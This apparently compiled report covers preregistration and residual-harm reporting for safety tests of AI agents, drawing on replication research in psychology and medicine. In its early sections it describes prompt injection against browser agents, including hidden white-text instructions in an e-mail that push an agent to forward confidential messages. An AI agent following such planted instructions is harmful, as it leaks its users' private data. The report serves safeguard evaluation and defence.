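# Preregistration and residual-harm reporting in safety tests of AI agents

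## What preregistration and residual harm mean for AI agent tests

AI agents are language models that browse, send e-mail, run commands and buy things on a user's behalf. Developers add safeguards, test whether they work, and usually choose what to publish after seeing the results. Two reforms would narrow that choice. Under preregistration, the tester records the test's questions, methods, outcome measures and planned analysis before any data exist, with a date that others can check. Under residual-harm reporting, the main result is the harm that still occurs with the safeguard switched on. The question is whether tests of deployed safeguards should follow both rules.

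### An agent and its safeguards

A chatbot returns text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, while an agent acts through tools such as a browser, an e-mail account or a command line. It usually works over many steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. The software around the model that gives it tools and memory and splits up its tasks is called the scaffold. An agent can send an e-mail or transfer money before anyone reads the record of the session.

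Suppose a company sells a browser agent that handles its customers' e-mail and shopping. When a customer asks it to reorder printer ink or answer the week's meeting requests, the agent opens the pages, reads, clicks, types and pays. The main danger is prompt injection, in which somebody tries to make the agent act against its user by hiding instructions in content it reads. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and a browser agent built on them, described a realistic case in November 2025. An e-mail that looks like a vendor's inquiry contains instructions in white text, invisible to the user, to forward confidential messages to an outside address before drafting the replies the user wanted.

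The company and product in the example are invented. The company's filter scans each web page for injected instructions before the agent reads it, and withholds any page that looks suspicious. The agent reads its mail in a webmail page, so the filter scans messages too.

Such a filter is one kind of mitigation, or safeguard, meaning anything added to reduce harm from a model or agent. For its browser agent, Anthropic lists training against malicious instructions, classifiers that scan incoming content, permissions that the user controls, a blocklist of high-risk sites and a confirmation step before certain risky actions. A survey, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), points out that the same model can carry different risks under different tools or approval procedures, so safety is a property of the whole system. Because safeguards interact, a result for the filter with confirmations turned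 on may not hold for customers who have turned them off.

### How a test runs

A test of the filter begins with a scenario made up of a mock shop, a mock inbox and a job for the agent, such as buying ink below a certain price. In an attack run, the tester plants an injection in one of the pages. In an ordinary run, the pages contain no injection, and the tester checks whether the filter still lets the agent do its job. The test software logs the agent's actions, and a judge then uses the log to decide whether the harmful act took place.

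The judge may be a fixed rule (such as checking whether a message went to the planted address), a person, or another language model with written marking instructions. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's state testing body, UK AISI, describes model graders that use rubrics written by domain experts and that the institute calibrates against human experts' scores. The score combines verdicts from many runs because the same agent can treat the same page differently on a second visit.

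In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) ran 5,040 trials on nine open-weight models, with 40 runs for each condition, a comparison group that faced no attack, and a separate success rate for each of six defences. Leong counted an attack as successful only if the agent sent an offending e-mail, not if it just drafted one. That rule is defensible, but counting drafts as well could give a higher success rate from the same logs.

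The figure is usually an attack success rate, the share of attacks that produce the harmful act. The rate depends on whether successes are counted per attempt or per scenario. Suppose testers make a hundred attempts in each of ten scenarios, and ten of the thousand attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 1 percent. The rate per scenario is 10 percent if all the successes were in one scenario, and 100 percent if each scenario had one success. If a report gives "1 percent" without the unit, readers can learn very little from it about the risk from an attacker who can keep trying.

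Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a more general point about red teaming, the practice of testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. A harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how the tester tried to bring out the harm, the scoring rule, the kind of attacker the tester had in mind and how the tester drew the sample. A tester who changes any of these after the fact can therefore change the rate even though the model stays the same.

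### What a registered plan fixes

The glossary of FORRT, a project on open and reproducible research, defines preregistration as publishing a study's plan before anyone has collected or examined the data. The plan is time-stamped and typically held by an independent party, so that outsiders can later check whether the researchers followed it. Researchers can embargo the plan at first, which lets a company keep its list of attacks private until it has tested against them.

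Some researchers use a lighter method. For *Masked Erosion* (2026), a study of how self-improving agents lose safeguards, the researchers froze their predictions and analysis code before each round and computed a hash of both, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the files. A hash is good evidence that a file has not changed, but weaker evidence of when it was created, unless someone outside the team held the hash at the time.

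Registration is a remedy for researcher degrees of freedom, the many defensible choices in a study that can bias its result. In the browser example, the tester has to decide which attacks to include, how many attempts to allow, whether a half-completed purchase counts as a harm, what to do with runs in which the mock shop crashed, and when to stop. No single answer is dishonest, but a tester who decides after seeing which answers give a lower figure will understate the residual harm and may not notice.

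Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that cheap runs make selective reporting worse, because anyone can try configurations until one works and leave the rest out of the paper. This is a reply to Horton and colleagues, who argued that registration helps where studies are expensive but adds little when a run costs a dollar and takes half a minute. Vaccaro is writing about behavioural experiments, in which agents play economic games or face moral dilemmas, but the argument seems even stronger for safeguard tests, since the tester often has a product waiting for release.

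A registered plan also separates confirmatory analysis, which tests what the researchers fixed before they saw the data, from exploratory analysis, which follows up what the data suggested. Both are worth publishing, but *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* warns that presenting exploratory analysis as confirmatory leads to overconfidence, whether or not anyone intended it, because hindsight can persuade researchers that they had expected the result all along. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports a registered forecast of how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking would behave in use. The researchers corrected their inputs after seeing the outcomes and obtained a statistically significant result, but declined to call it confirmatory.

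A test of the filter yields a dozen numbers, including injections flagged, clean pages wrongly blocked, tasks completed, and attacks that succeeded by type and by site. With that many, one is likely to look good. Naming a primary outcome in advance guards against outcome switching, in which researchers report a different main outcome from the one they planned and do not mention the change. For clinical trials, the *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* defines the primary outcome as the prespecified outcome of greatest importance to stakeholders such as patients and clinicians, and says researchers should base the sample size on it. The companion guideline for trial protocols, the *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, recommends naming just one.

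Registration is different from reproducibility. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that anyone who publishes a claim that a model is "adequately mitigated" should share the prompts, code and scoring rules behind it, confidentially if necessary. This would let others rerun the test but would not show how many other tests the developer had run first. Vaccaro argues more generally that open code lets others repeat the final approach but does not show the abandoned ones.

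### What counts as residual harm

The term "residual harm" adapts "residual risk", which NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's AI risk framework, defines as "risk remaining after risk treatment". It treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. According to NIST, documenting residual risk requires the provider to think through the risks of deployment and tells users what could happen to them. Residual harm is the same idea applied to harm that a tester can observe or estimate. With the filter running, the browser agent's residual harm would include the messages that still reach a stranger and the purchases that the customer never wanted.

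Residual harm is different from the filter's error rate. The filter may miss an injection that the agent then reads and ignores, so the miss causes no harm. It may also be very accurate on the pages it scans while the attack comes in by another route. In Leong's study, one of the six defences used a classifier that got all 12 of its held-out examples right. The defence gave no meaningful protection because the classifier checked the user's request, and the malicious text arrived in a retrieved document. A report on the classifier alone would have been accurate but would not have helped anyone decide whether to trust the agent.

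Residual harm is the harm that remains with a safeguard in place, not the reduction the safeguard brings. A filter that cuts successful attacks from 40 in a hundred to 4 and one that cuts them from 10 in a thousand to 1 can both be called "90 percent effective", but the first leaves customers exposed to 4 successful attacks in a hundred and the second to 1 in a thousand. A report can make residual harm its primary result and still include the figure without the safeguard. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should publish tests from before and after mitigation, since a model may look safe only because it is not yet very capable, and its safeguards may then fail on a more capable successor.

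Browser agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The expected residual harm over a very large number of real sessions may be small, but 129 scenarios cannot show that it is zero, and that harm also depends on attackers whom the testers did not choose.

### Either proposal without the other

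A company can adopt one of these reforms without the other. If the browser company registers a careful plan whose primary outcome is the share of known injections that the filter flags, then follows the plan and publishes whatever it finds, readers can see that it didn't pick its result afterward. But it has chosen a flattering measure, and its customers still don't know how often the agent gives away their mail. If the company instead registers nothing, tries several sets of attacks, and publishes the residual harm from the set that did the least damage, it reports the right measure, but readers can't tell how it arrived at the number. Even adopting both reforms doesn't ensure that the attacks are strong, because a company could register a weak test and honestly report that few attacks succeeded.

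*PREP-Eval v1.0* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations in which the evaluator registers the plan before collecting data and explains every deviation at the end. Its worked cases include red teaming and a customer-service agent, but it leaves the choice of success measure to the evaluator. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) derives a reporting framework from 52 papers and includes preregistration at the design stage, but its platform leaves the registered plans to outside registries. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, an online proposal for a registry, is aimed instead at researchers' tendency to publish only experiments that worked.

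Bowen and colleagues argue for reporting residual harm but do not ask for preregistration. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, lists "residual harm severity" among its measures for pre-deployment tests. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* calls for release decisions that bound residual risk in the intended setting, instead of a single global score.

Registration remains rare. Gringras (2026), in the registered study *Safety Under Scaffolding*, calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The handful of registered or frozen plans from 2026 are too few to overturn that judgement.

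No single source appears to propose both preregistration and residual-harm reporting for the safeguards of AI agents. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, a security vendor's research group, comes closest. Kaur wants developers to register harm categories, target rates, sampling and decision criteria before they decide on deployment, and then to publish an upper bound on the harm rate for each category. But this proposal is for red-team tests of models, and the bound is one of 22 entries in a template. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026) contains a preregistered protocol whose primary endpoints include how often safety gates let risky deployments through and how often they block safe ones. The gates act on whole deployments, not on an agent's actions, and the paper reports no experiments.

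Leong comes close to combining preregistration with residual-harm reporting, having registered 115 comparisons before collecting data and reported how often attacks succeeded under each defence. Most of those comparisons seem to have been with the undefended agent, so they would test how much each defence reduced successful attacks rather than how many still succeeded. Leong also used simulated tools and makes no claim about rates in real deployments.

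## What medicine and psychology learned from registering studies in advance

Registration is rare in AI safety, but medicine and psychology have years of experience with it. The American trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and psychologists began registering studies in the early 2010s, when many of them had come to doubt the results in their own journals. Experience in both fields suggests that registration probably helps, mostly where somebody checks the finished paper against the plan.

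### How flexible analysis produces false findings

Psychologists usually test a claim by asking how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one they found. If the answer is 5 percent or less, they call the result statistically significant. A researcher who tests for an effect that doesn't exist should therefore get a significant result, called a false positive, about one time in twenty. But that holds only for a single test chosen in advance. With two independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent, and with twenty it is about 64 percent.

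In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) estimated how ordinary research choices change the nominal 5 percent false-positive rate. They simulated 15,000 experiments with random data, usually with 20 participants per group, so that there was no real effect to find. They analysed each sample in every way that a given choice allowed, and counted a false positive whenever at least one analysis reached significance.

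| Choice left open until after seeing data | False-positive rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5% |
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 participants per group if the result is not yet significant | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
| Outcome and sample size together | 14.4% |
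| Outcome, sample size and gender together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Simmons and colleagues also did this with real people. They reported on 20 students who had listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece. According to their birth dates, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, a significant difference. Everything in the report was true, but the researchers left out that there had been 34 students and a third song, that the students had answered about a dozen questions, and that the researchers had checked for significance after roughly every ten participants. They also left out that the difference was significant only after adjusting for the age of each student's father.

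Simmons and colleagues did all this on purpose, but Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can get the same result without trying. Let *y* be the data, φ the choices about how to analyse them, and *T* the resulting test. In a registered study, the researcher fixes φ beforehand and computes *T*(*y*; φ). Someone who is fishing computes many versions and reports the best. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers do neither. They compute a single test, *T*(*y*; φ(*y*)), but they would have chosen a different one if the data had been different.

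In one example, researchers expect Democrats to do better on a maths test about health care and Republicans to do better on one about the military. If the pattern appears only among men, the researchers can say that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women are more sensitive to context. Even if they ran only one analysis and had the hypothesis all along, their false-positive rate will be well above 5 percent. A safeguard tester who looks at the logs and then sensibly decides not to count crashed runs has the same problem.

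### The replication crisis

For *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), 270 contributors repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. They registered each protocol first and used the original materials where they could. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did. The average effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

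Flexible analysis is only one possible cause of that drop. Journals prefer significant results, so failures stay unpublished, and small studies that reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect. A replication can also miss a real effect or differ from the original in an important way.

A newer and broader project, reported in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026), had somewhat better results. It tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About 49 percent of the papers and 55 percent of the claims replicated, but the median effect still fell by more than half, from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The replicators had selected only positive claims, so some decline would be expected even if the original research was sound.

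### What changed when researchers registered

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which had been registered in advance, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, all of which had been registered in advance, only 2 (8 percent) found one.

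Because registration and date coincide exactly, anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the drop. Kaplan and Irvin found that 64 percent of the later trials tested against a placebo, up from 60 percent, so the later trials were not using tougher comparisons. Nearly all of the later trials had some industry support, which should have made positive results more likely. But ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the drop.

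More persuasive evidence comes from within the later trials, where 12 of the 25 found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main result afterward, nearly half the trials could have reported a success, close to the old rate. This doesn't prove that earlier investigators switched outcomes, but it shows how much room they had to do so. Even so, 8 percent looks low for large trials in general. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (27.5 percent) significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. Some of the fall may therefore have come from the institute's choice of questions.

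Psychology has a stricter form of registration called the registered report. As *Practical routes to preregistration* explains, researchers send a journal their plan before collecting any data. If reviewers approve it, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the agreed methods. After approval, they can make only minor changes, with the editor's permission, though they may add exploratory analyses. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it.

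Scheel and colleagues (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared results for the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 randomly chosen ordinary papers. The results were positive in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the registered reports. Psychologists are unlikely to guess right 96 percent of the time, so something was probably filtering or inflating the ordinary results.

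But nobody had assigned studies to the two formats at random. Researchers may prefer registered reports for risky ideas, or for repeating findings they distrust, and such studies would fail more often in either format. Registered reports also combine a fixed plan with early review and guaranteed publication, so even a fair comparison would not show which of these caused the difference.

Posting a plan may do little by itself. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) reviews four earlier comparisons of registered and unregistered studies in psychology. Registered studies had fewer positive results in the three comparisons that included registered reports. In the fourth, where registration meant only posting a plan on a registry, around 68 percent of results were positive with or without registration.

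Wiseman and Watt then examined a registry for parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities, at the University of Edinburgh. Its administrators review each confirmatory plan closely and have asked for revisions to almost every one. Researchers cannot change or withdraw a plan once testing starts. Registered studies supported 16 of their 100 hypotheses, while unregistered studies in the same journals supported 95 of 204. Wiseman and Watt conclude that registries work only with real scrutiny and transparency. Their conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is thin because Watt helped found the registry, the analysis was itself exploratory, and only 38 of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had posted results.

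### How registration fails in practice

Medical researchers often depart from their registered plans without saying so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a trial reporting standard that asks authors to report each planned outcome and declare any change. *COMPare* counted openly declared changes as correct, but 58 of the 67 trials still had discrepancies. Researchers correctly reported 76 percent of the planned primary outcomes and 55 percent of the secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them, more than five per trial.

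Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. Editors at the *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results.

The audit measured departures from the plan but not the bias they caused, and the team did not judge the reasons for them. The audit cites a 2015 review covering eight studies of how switching outcomes affected statistical significance. In half the trials, switching favoured significant results.

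Psychologists also report their studies incompletely. A comparison of published experiments with their questionnaires found that about 40 percent did not fully report the experimental conditions and about 70 percent did not report all the outcomes. The reported effects were about twice as large as the unreported ones. Wiseman and Watt note that about a third of registered clinical trials have a discrepancy in the primary outcome, and they see little reason to expect psychologists to do better.

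In 2024, some of registration's best-known advocates had to retract a paper over their own claims about registration. The paper, *High replicability of newly-discovered social-behavioral findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2023), reported on 16 new findings from four laboratories and gave a replication rate of 86 percent. One of its authors was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes registration. According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), two critics read the paper as attributing the replication rate to practices such as large samples and registration.

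Those critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, objected that the study's design could not support a causal claim. In *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, they also pointed out that the project had not originally set out to measure replicability, and that its authors had not registered the relevant analyses, despite reporting that they had.

*Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper after an investigation of more than seven months. The retraction notice lists, among other problems, "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data", as quoted in Jessica's (2024) blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. Jessica, a computer scientist whom the journal had asked to help review the case, had also looked for the registrations the authors had claimed for their pilot studies and found only a handful. The authors said they were "embarrassed by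 our elementary errors", according to Hill (2024), in *Science paper about importance of scientific rigor retracted*.

The journal published a false claim of registration, and outsiders were able to expose it because the project's files were public. The retraction doesn't show that registration is useless, since the study could not have settled whether it works.

### Whether registration can help when the theory is weak

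Szollosi and colleagues (2020) raise a more basic objection in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*. They argue that a statistical test is informative only to the extent that its statistical model matches the theory being tested, so when the match is poor, committing to an analysis in advance does little to improve the theory. They also see little reason to expect that writing a plan will help researchers develop better theories.

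Supporters of open-science reforms can accept much of this. *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* calls such reforms necessary but not sufficient, because even a literature full of replicable findings might not add up to cumulative knowledge. *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, which appeared before the objection, makes the narrower case that registration reduces unnoticed flexibility and so helps readers tell planned from unplanned work. Wagenmakers, in *The Pros and Cons of Preregistration*, defends it as protection against biases everyone has, such as hindsight bias. Neither benefit requires a good theory. In slides, Lakens (2025) quotes Syed's harsher reply that most criticism of registration is "half-baked".

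Szollosi and colleagues have a point about weak theory. In Gelman and Loken's example, researchers could base their choice of analysis on the data only because the theory was vague enough to fit almost any pattern. A sharper theory would have ruled out most of the options, but so would a registered plan, which researchers can write before they have a sharper theory. Parapsychology has no accepted account of how psychic powers might work, yet its registered studies reported far fewer successes. If registration was responsible, it can reduce false positives without repairing the theory, though the results that survive may still mean very little.

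There is also evidence against the worry that registration makes research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour and about the same for novelty and creativity.

### How medical trials came to report harms

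A trial can follow its plan perfectly and still give patients little information about harm. In Kaplan and Irvin's sample, 6 of the 30 earlier trials did not report total deaths, and another 5 were too small to detect a difference in them. All 25 later trials reported deaths.

In two of the later trials, anyone who read only the primary outcome would have missed the harm. ACCORD, a diabetes trial, found no significant difference between the groups in its primary outcome, which combined heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, but total deaths were significantly higher with the treatment being tested. In SANDS, the treatment significantly improved the primary outcome, the thickness of an artery wall, but the patients who received it had significantly more adverse events. By contrast, the primary outcome in the earlier Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial was cardiac death or arrest,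 so the harm it found was the main result.

CONSORT's main checklist long had only one item on harms. In 2004, the group behind it published an extension, CONSORT Harms, which asks authors to define the adverse events they looked for, explain how they collected the data, and give figures for each treatment group. It warns against vaguely calling a drug "well tolerated" and against lumping mild and severe events together. Authors applied it unevenly, and the 2022 update showed how to build its items into the main checklist. A report on the browser agent that gave only a total of "security incidents" would also lump mild and severe events together, since it would count a misplaced click the same as a leaked inbox.

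### What carries over to tests of safeguards

The 61 percent figure is the chance of wrongly declaring that an effect exists, so it does not apply to safeguard tests, which usually estimate a rate. Flexible choices would lower that estimate by some unknown amount.

Psychologists usually hope to find a difference, whereas developers testing a safeguard hope to find that almost no attacks got through. A small or weak test makes that result more likely, just as a trial with too few patients can make a dangerous drug look safe. Registration in psychology and medicine mainly restrains claims that something works, but developers registering a safeguard test also have to justify the number of runs and the strength of the attacks.

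Large clinical trials are hard to hide because they involve patients, funders and ethics committees. But a company can test an agent in an afternoon and register the "plan" the next morning, after seeing the result. Vaccaro therefore wants researchers to disclose their pilot work when they register, including how many prompts and models they tried. This relies on honesty, though perhaps less than it seems to. Simmons and colleagues say that under their own disclosure rules, a researcher who could once quietly leave something out would now have to write something false.

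Enforcement looks harder for AI. The COMPare team needed between one and seven hours to check each trial, and it was dealing with journals that had publicly promised to follow a standard. AI developers mostly publish their own safety results, with no editor to hold them to a plan. The closest equivalent to a registered report would be for an outside evaluator to approve the plan beforehand and have the right to publish the results, whatever they were. If Wiseman and Watt are right about scrutiny, that would probably do more good than just time-stamping the plan.

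An AI tester can often repeat an agent experiment in a day, whereas replicating 100 psychology studies took 270 people several years. This makes it easier for AI testers to follow the advice of Simmons and colleagues for exploratory work, which is to explore freely, settle on a design and analysis, and then run exactly that again on new data. For the browser filter, this would mean a second run with attacks that nobody had used while designing the test.

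However, the results may not stay valid for long. A drug stays the same after approval, and publishing a trial does not change the disease. But developers keep updating models and filters, and attackers study what developers publish, so a registered result for the browser filter could be out of date within weeks, even if everyone had followed the plan.

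## How choices made after seeing results can change a safety score

The tester makes at least nine choices between the browser agent's first run and the publication of the attack success rate. The table lists them in the order they come up, each with an option that might lower the rate and that a careful tester could defend.

| Choice | Defensible option that might lower the rate |
| --- | --- |
| Model version | Report only the newest release, because customers will soon move to it |
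| Scaffold | Turn on the confirmation step, because that is the default |
| Attack set | Drop attacks that look unrealistic |
| Number of attempts | Allow one per scenario, because a customer opens most pages once |
| Excluded scenarios | Leave out runs in which the mock shop crashed |
| Judge | Replace a judge that flagged some harmless actions |
| Refusals and errors | Count a run that ended in an error as safe, because the attacker got nothing |
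| Stopping point | Stop after 100 runs, because the rate seems to have settled |
| Headline result | Lead with e-mail, because customers care about it most |

Even with only two options for each choice, a tester who waits for the results has 512 versions of the test to choose from.

### A catalogue of choices and a simulation

Vaccaro lists 31 such choices in experiments with AI agents, under seven headings that run from selecting the agent to reporting the results. Some are familiar from psychology, such as dropping outliers or testing several outcomes. Others are specific to AI, including the agent's tools and memory, the order of its instructions, and whether the software retries a failed response. Another is the inference budget, which limits, for example, how much text the agent can produce and how many tool calls it can make.

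Even a setting chosen for innocent reasons, such as the step budget, can make a safeguard look better than it is. An agent that runs out of steps before it can forward a stolen e-mail will count as safe, though it may also fail to finish the customer's shopping. A tester who cuts the budget to save money, sees the attack rate fall and keeps the setting has lowered the measured rate without improving the filter.

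To show how far such choices can move a result, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift toward a number someone has just mentioned (the anchor). The simulation combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), three anchor distances, three ways of delivering the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Each of the 2,430 combinations produced its own anchoring index. An index of zero means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

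The models' anchoring indices ranged from strongly negative, meaning that estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could have picked three models from different companies and reported consistent, human-like anchoring, which would have seemed like a robustness check. Another could have picked a different set and reported no anchoring.

Vaccaro offers this as an illustration, and an anchoring index isn't a safety score. The simulation also mixes two kinds of variation. Whether to drop outliers is purely an analytical choice, but the nine models may really differ in how much a number shifts their answers, so some of the spread would remain even if every researcher registered a plan. Registration would stop a researcher from quietly picking the most convenient combination, but the result would still hold only for the combinations tested.

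### Reporting the best of several fair tests

Selection can mislead even when each test is fair. Suppose the browser company has five sets of injections, and that every set has a true success rate of 5 percent with the filter switched on. The tester makes 100 independent attempts with each set. For any one set, the chance of seeing two successes or fewer is the sum of the chances of seeing none, one and two:

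0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ + 4,950 × 0.05² × 0.95⁹⁸ ≈ 0.118

The 4,950 is the number of ways to pick two attempts out of 100. So a tester with a single set has about a 12 percent chance of observing a rate of 2 percent or less. With five sets, the chance that at least one of them shows such a rate is

1 − (1 − 0.118)⁵ ≈ 0.47

A company that tries all five and publishes the lowest therefore has nearly an even chance of reporting 2 percent or less. The lowest of the five averages about 2.6 percent, roughly half the true rate. If the company pooled all 500 attempts, its chance of seeing 2 percent or less would be about one in 2,000.

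More attempts would solve this particular problem. With 1,000 attempts per set, a set with a true rate of 5 percent would almost never show 2 percent. But real attack sets differ in strength, and more attempts won't help if the company publishes only the result for the weakest set. They also won't correct for a lenient judge or a favorable scaffold, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

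### Six models, four benchmarks and three scaffolds

Gringras measured how much several of these choices affect scores on real safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Gringras tested six models as they stood in February 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2. One benchmark tests for social bias, another for common misconceptions, and a third for whether a model refuses harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. A fourth tests for sycophancy, which means agreeing with whatever opinion the user has expressed.

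Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can call simple tools, here a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first copy's answer, and the first copy may then revise it. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, answers them in separate calls to the model, and combines the results.

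Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112. Most of the excluded responses were 2,000 sycophancy answers that came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged over the four benchmarks, models gave safe answers 75.9 percent of the time when used directly, 75.1 percent with ReAct, 75.0 percent with the critic and 68.6 percent with map-reduce. The map-reduce rate was 7.3 points lower than the rate for direct use, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.4 to 8.1.

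In the registered plan, Gringras also set a margin for calling two conditions equivalent. The whole 90 percent confidence interval for their difference had to fall within 2 points of zero. ReAct and the critic both passed, although both differences from direct use were statistically significant. Their intervals reached 1.2 and 1.4 points below direct use, so both would have failed with a 1-point margin. Someone who chose the margin after seeing those intervals could have reported either that the scaffolds made no practical difference or that equivalence was unproven.

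The choice to average scores also mattered, because it hid differences between benchmarks and models. When each benchmark was considered separately, only 4 of the 12 comparisons between a scaffold and direct use met the 2-point margin. The critic lowered scores by about 7.6 points on the bias benchmark and raised them by about 4.1 on the misconceptions benchmark, and these changes partly cancelled out in the average. On sycophancy, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse with it and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. A developer could have used the sycophancy benchmark to argue that map-reduce was dangerous, harmless or helpful, depending on which model it reported.

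Some of the drop in scores under map-reduce came from how the test measured safety. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question. When Gringras restored the options for 200 questions and five models, four of the models recovered between 40 and 91 percent of the loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. Running these benchmarks through this scaffold would still produce the lower scores, but the models had not necessarily become less safe by that much.

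### The effect of question format and scoring

Because of the problem with the missing options, Gringras compared the two formats directly. Five models answered 220 matched questions, both with answer options and in free text, producing 4,400 responses. Gringras froze the design before collecting the data but treats the experiment as exploratory.

| Benchmark | Safe or correct, multiple choice | Safe or correct, open-ended |
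| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% |
| Misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% |
| Facts about AI (not a safety test) | 77.0% | 76.0% |
| General knowledge (not a safety test) | 85.4% | 76.2% |

On the three safety benchmarks, scores were about 5 to 20 points higher in the open-ended version than in the multiple-choice version. The format also changed which model looked best. On the sycophancy benchmark, GPT-5.2 scored highest in the multiple-choice version, at 57.1 percent, and Opus 4.6 scored highest in the open-ended version, at 75.0 percent. A fixed rule scored the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect both the format and the judge. The cause hardly matters to someone choosing which number to publish, because both versions are reasonable tests of the same thing.

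The scoring rule alone could also change the findings. For the refusal benchmark, the registered plan specified a language model as judge. Gringras compared its verdicts with those of a cruder rule that looked for typical refusal keywords. The keyword rule would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. Under that rule, information appeared to have leaked in 39.3 percent of the scaffolds' intermediate calls, compared with 4.4 percent under the judge. DeepSeek also appeared to soften by 14.2 points on borderline questions under the keyword rule, but the judge's verdicts showed a 3.6-point change in the other direction. The fifth finding, about models refusing too much, was much the same under either method.

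The judge is imperfect. A second model agreed with it on about 95 percent of 3,451 sampled labels, which supports its accuracy, but two language models can make the same mistake. Still, the comparison of the two rules shows that someone who tried both and kept the more striking results could have published several effects that probably don't exist.

Even the rules for reading models' answers affected the results. Gemini's multiple-choice score fell by 1.6 points with ReAct when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, but rose by 0.6 points when they were left out. Llama 4 often reasoned at length before settling on an answer, and reading its last stated answer instead of its first raised its accuracy on one version of the bias test from 76.7 to 93.0 percent.

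Programming errors can also change a safety score. In a small side study of commercial agent frameworks, the scoring script sometimes read the pronoun "I" as the letter of an answer. Fixing the bug shrank the gap between two frameworks from 48 points to 15. Gringras found it by reading the raw answers, after a check of many alternative analyses had missed it. Developers will probably read the logs closely when an attack rate is alarming, but may not when it is reassuring. If so, honest debugging will tend to lower published rates.

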